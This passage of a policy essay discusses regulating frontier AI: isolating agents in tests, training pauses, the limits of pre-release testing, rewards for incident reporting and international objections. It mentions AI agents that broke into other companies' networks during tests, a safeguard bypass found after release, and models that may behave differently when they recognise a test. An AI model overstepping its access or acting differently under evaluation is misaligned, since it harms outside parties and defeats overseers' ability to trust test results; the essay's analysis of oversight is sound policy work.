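Isolating agents during testing would come closer to the tanks. An agent cannot break into another company's network from a computer with no outside connection. But someone has to set up the isolation correctly, which Anthropic failed to do in the tests that led to its break-ins. A rule requiring physical disconnection would leave less room for mistakes than one allowing software filters, but it would make some tests less realistic.

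Amodei also wants American developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. This rule is simple to state, but inspectors would need training records to enforce it. Waiting would also set developers back. Anthropic has delayed training a new model by at least six weeks, and Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the rule applied to all American developers, none would fall behind its American rivals by waiting, but foreign developers could continue without a pause.

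A fixed test before release would be easier to verify, but passing it would not mean the system was safe. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one request out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 requests would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time, but if the model answered a million similar requests a day, it would give dangerous help about 100 times a day. Developers could also train a model to do well on a familiar test, and a model that recognised a test might behave differently in use.

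The case of Fable 5 shows that a good test result may settle little. Before its release, Anthropic, the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none of them found a way to bypass the safeguards very broadly. Soon after the release, the American government ordered the suspension, and Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a bypass. The company replied that the technique was narrow and had found only minor, previously known weaknesses. Whoever was right, they could not have settled how much risk to accept by arguing about the test for months.

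Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, warn that a certificate can fail because nobody carries out its requirements, or because the programme does not achieve its purpose. A test could be administered perfectly and still not achieve its purpose. They recommend basing certificates on requirements of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as the technology changes. Governments could keep the test as a minimum requirement and continue monitoring the model after release.

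### Rewards for reporting

The meningitis vaccine encouraged African countries to report cases because they had to report them to get it. AI developers currently receive little in return for reporting an incident. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the break-ins before the public knew. Both later received more questions from Brussels, and Stanciuc's (2026) *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* describes American demands for records. The American demands may be unrelated to the reports to Brussels, but another developer might still conclude that it is safer not to report.

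Protecting developers from penalties would give them more reason to report. Suppose a developer, like the government in the outbreak example, loses 100 if it reports and 120 if it stays silent and is exposed, and that 60 of the 100 comes from regulators. Reporting is then the better choice only if exposure is at least 83 percent likely. If regulators waive the 60 for developers that report promptly, the loss from reporting falls to 40 and the threshold falls to 33 percent. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which makes exposure more likely and so gives developers another reason to report.

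A developer that expects to be forgiven might take less care to prevent incidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration deals with this by limiting what it forgives. It generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to a confidential system within ten days, but it does not protect deliberate violations or accidents. AI regulators could similarly forgive an unexpected failure that a company reports promptly, and still punish a company that ignored known dangers.

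Shared threat information could be another reward for following the rules. In November 2026 France led a declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, that promises early warnings of serious incidents and a public collection of risk assessments in a common format. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes a law professor who agrees with the declaration's contents but expects it to fail without regulators to follow up. Anyone can read a public collection, so developers benefit from it equally whether or not they contribute.

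Governments could instead share detailed threat information only with members that report their own incidents. Withholding an urgent warning from a hospital because its government had not joined would be hard to defend, so it makes more sense to withhold technical help or early access to strong defensive models. Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe. Such access could give a country without its own leading developer a strong reason to adopt a standard. But it would also make that country dependent on the US government, which showed in June that it could end foreign access in one evening.

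### Objections that apply to several proposals

The United States and China can train the most powerful models and may not need other countries' approval. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an adviser saying that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, because the country lacks the right chips. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call.

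A coalition would have more influence than Canada alone, because AI developers want European customers even if the developers' governments could manage without those sales. The Netherlands, which did sign, also has the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But these countries rely on the United States for defence, so they might hesitate to use that influence. Because there are so few leading states, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the danger, and each would get a large share of the benefit from its own restraint.

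Most of the proposals also leave out military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's law excludes systems sold solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and that many other countries make similar exceptions. These rules therefore omit the field in which states have most to fear from falling behind, and only an arms control agreement with its own inspections could cover it.

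Controls that work on ships can also fail on models. A tanker has to enter port, but a person in a country with strict rules can use a model running elsewhere. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after a recall, so regulators would have to act before a developer published the weights. They could still press payment companies and large data centres to refuse banned services, though this would deter ordinary businesses more than criminals. Controls on training would also help somewhat, because copying a model does not make it more capable.

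Smaller companies worry that the largest developers will write rules that only they can afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request to loosen antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. In CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), he accuses a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". Cohere competes with those companies, but the concern is reasonable. Governments could apply the expensive requirements only to the most capable models and pay for independent testing.

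If only American allies could get certificates, China might see a ban on chip exports as an attempt to hold it back. Opening certification to any country that met the same published standard would answer part of this objection, but the founding states would still have chosen the standard.

Technology may also change faster than the rules. According to the European Commission, the EU's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, how far people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself. Rules can specify who must report an incident and who may halt a model, and leave the tests to a body that can revise them quickly. But countries would adopt each revision at different speeds, so for a time they would be running different tests. ICAO had the same difficulty with its climb instructions in 2007.
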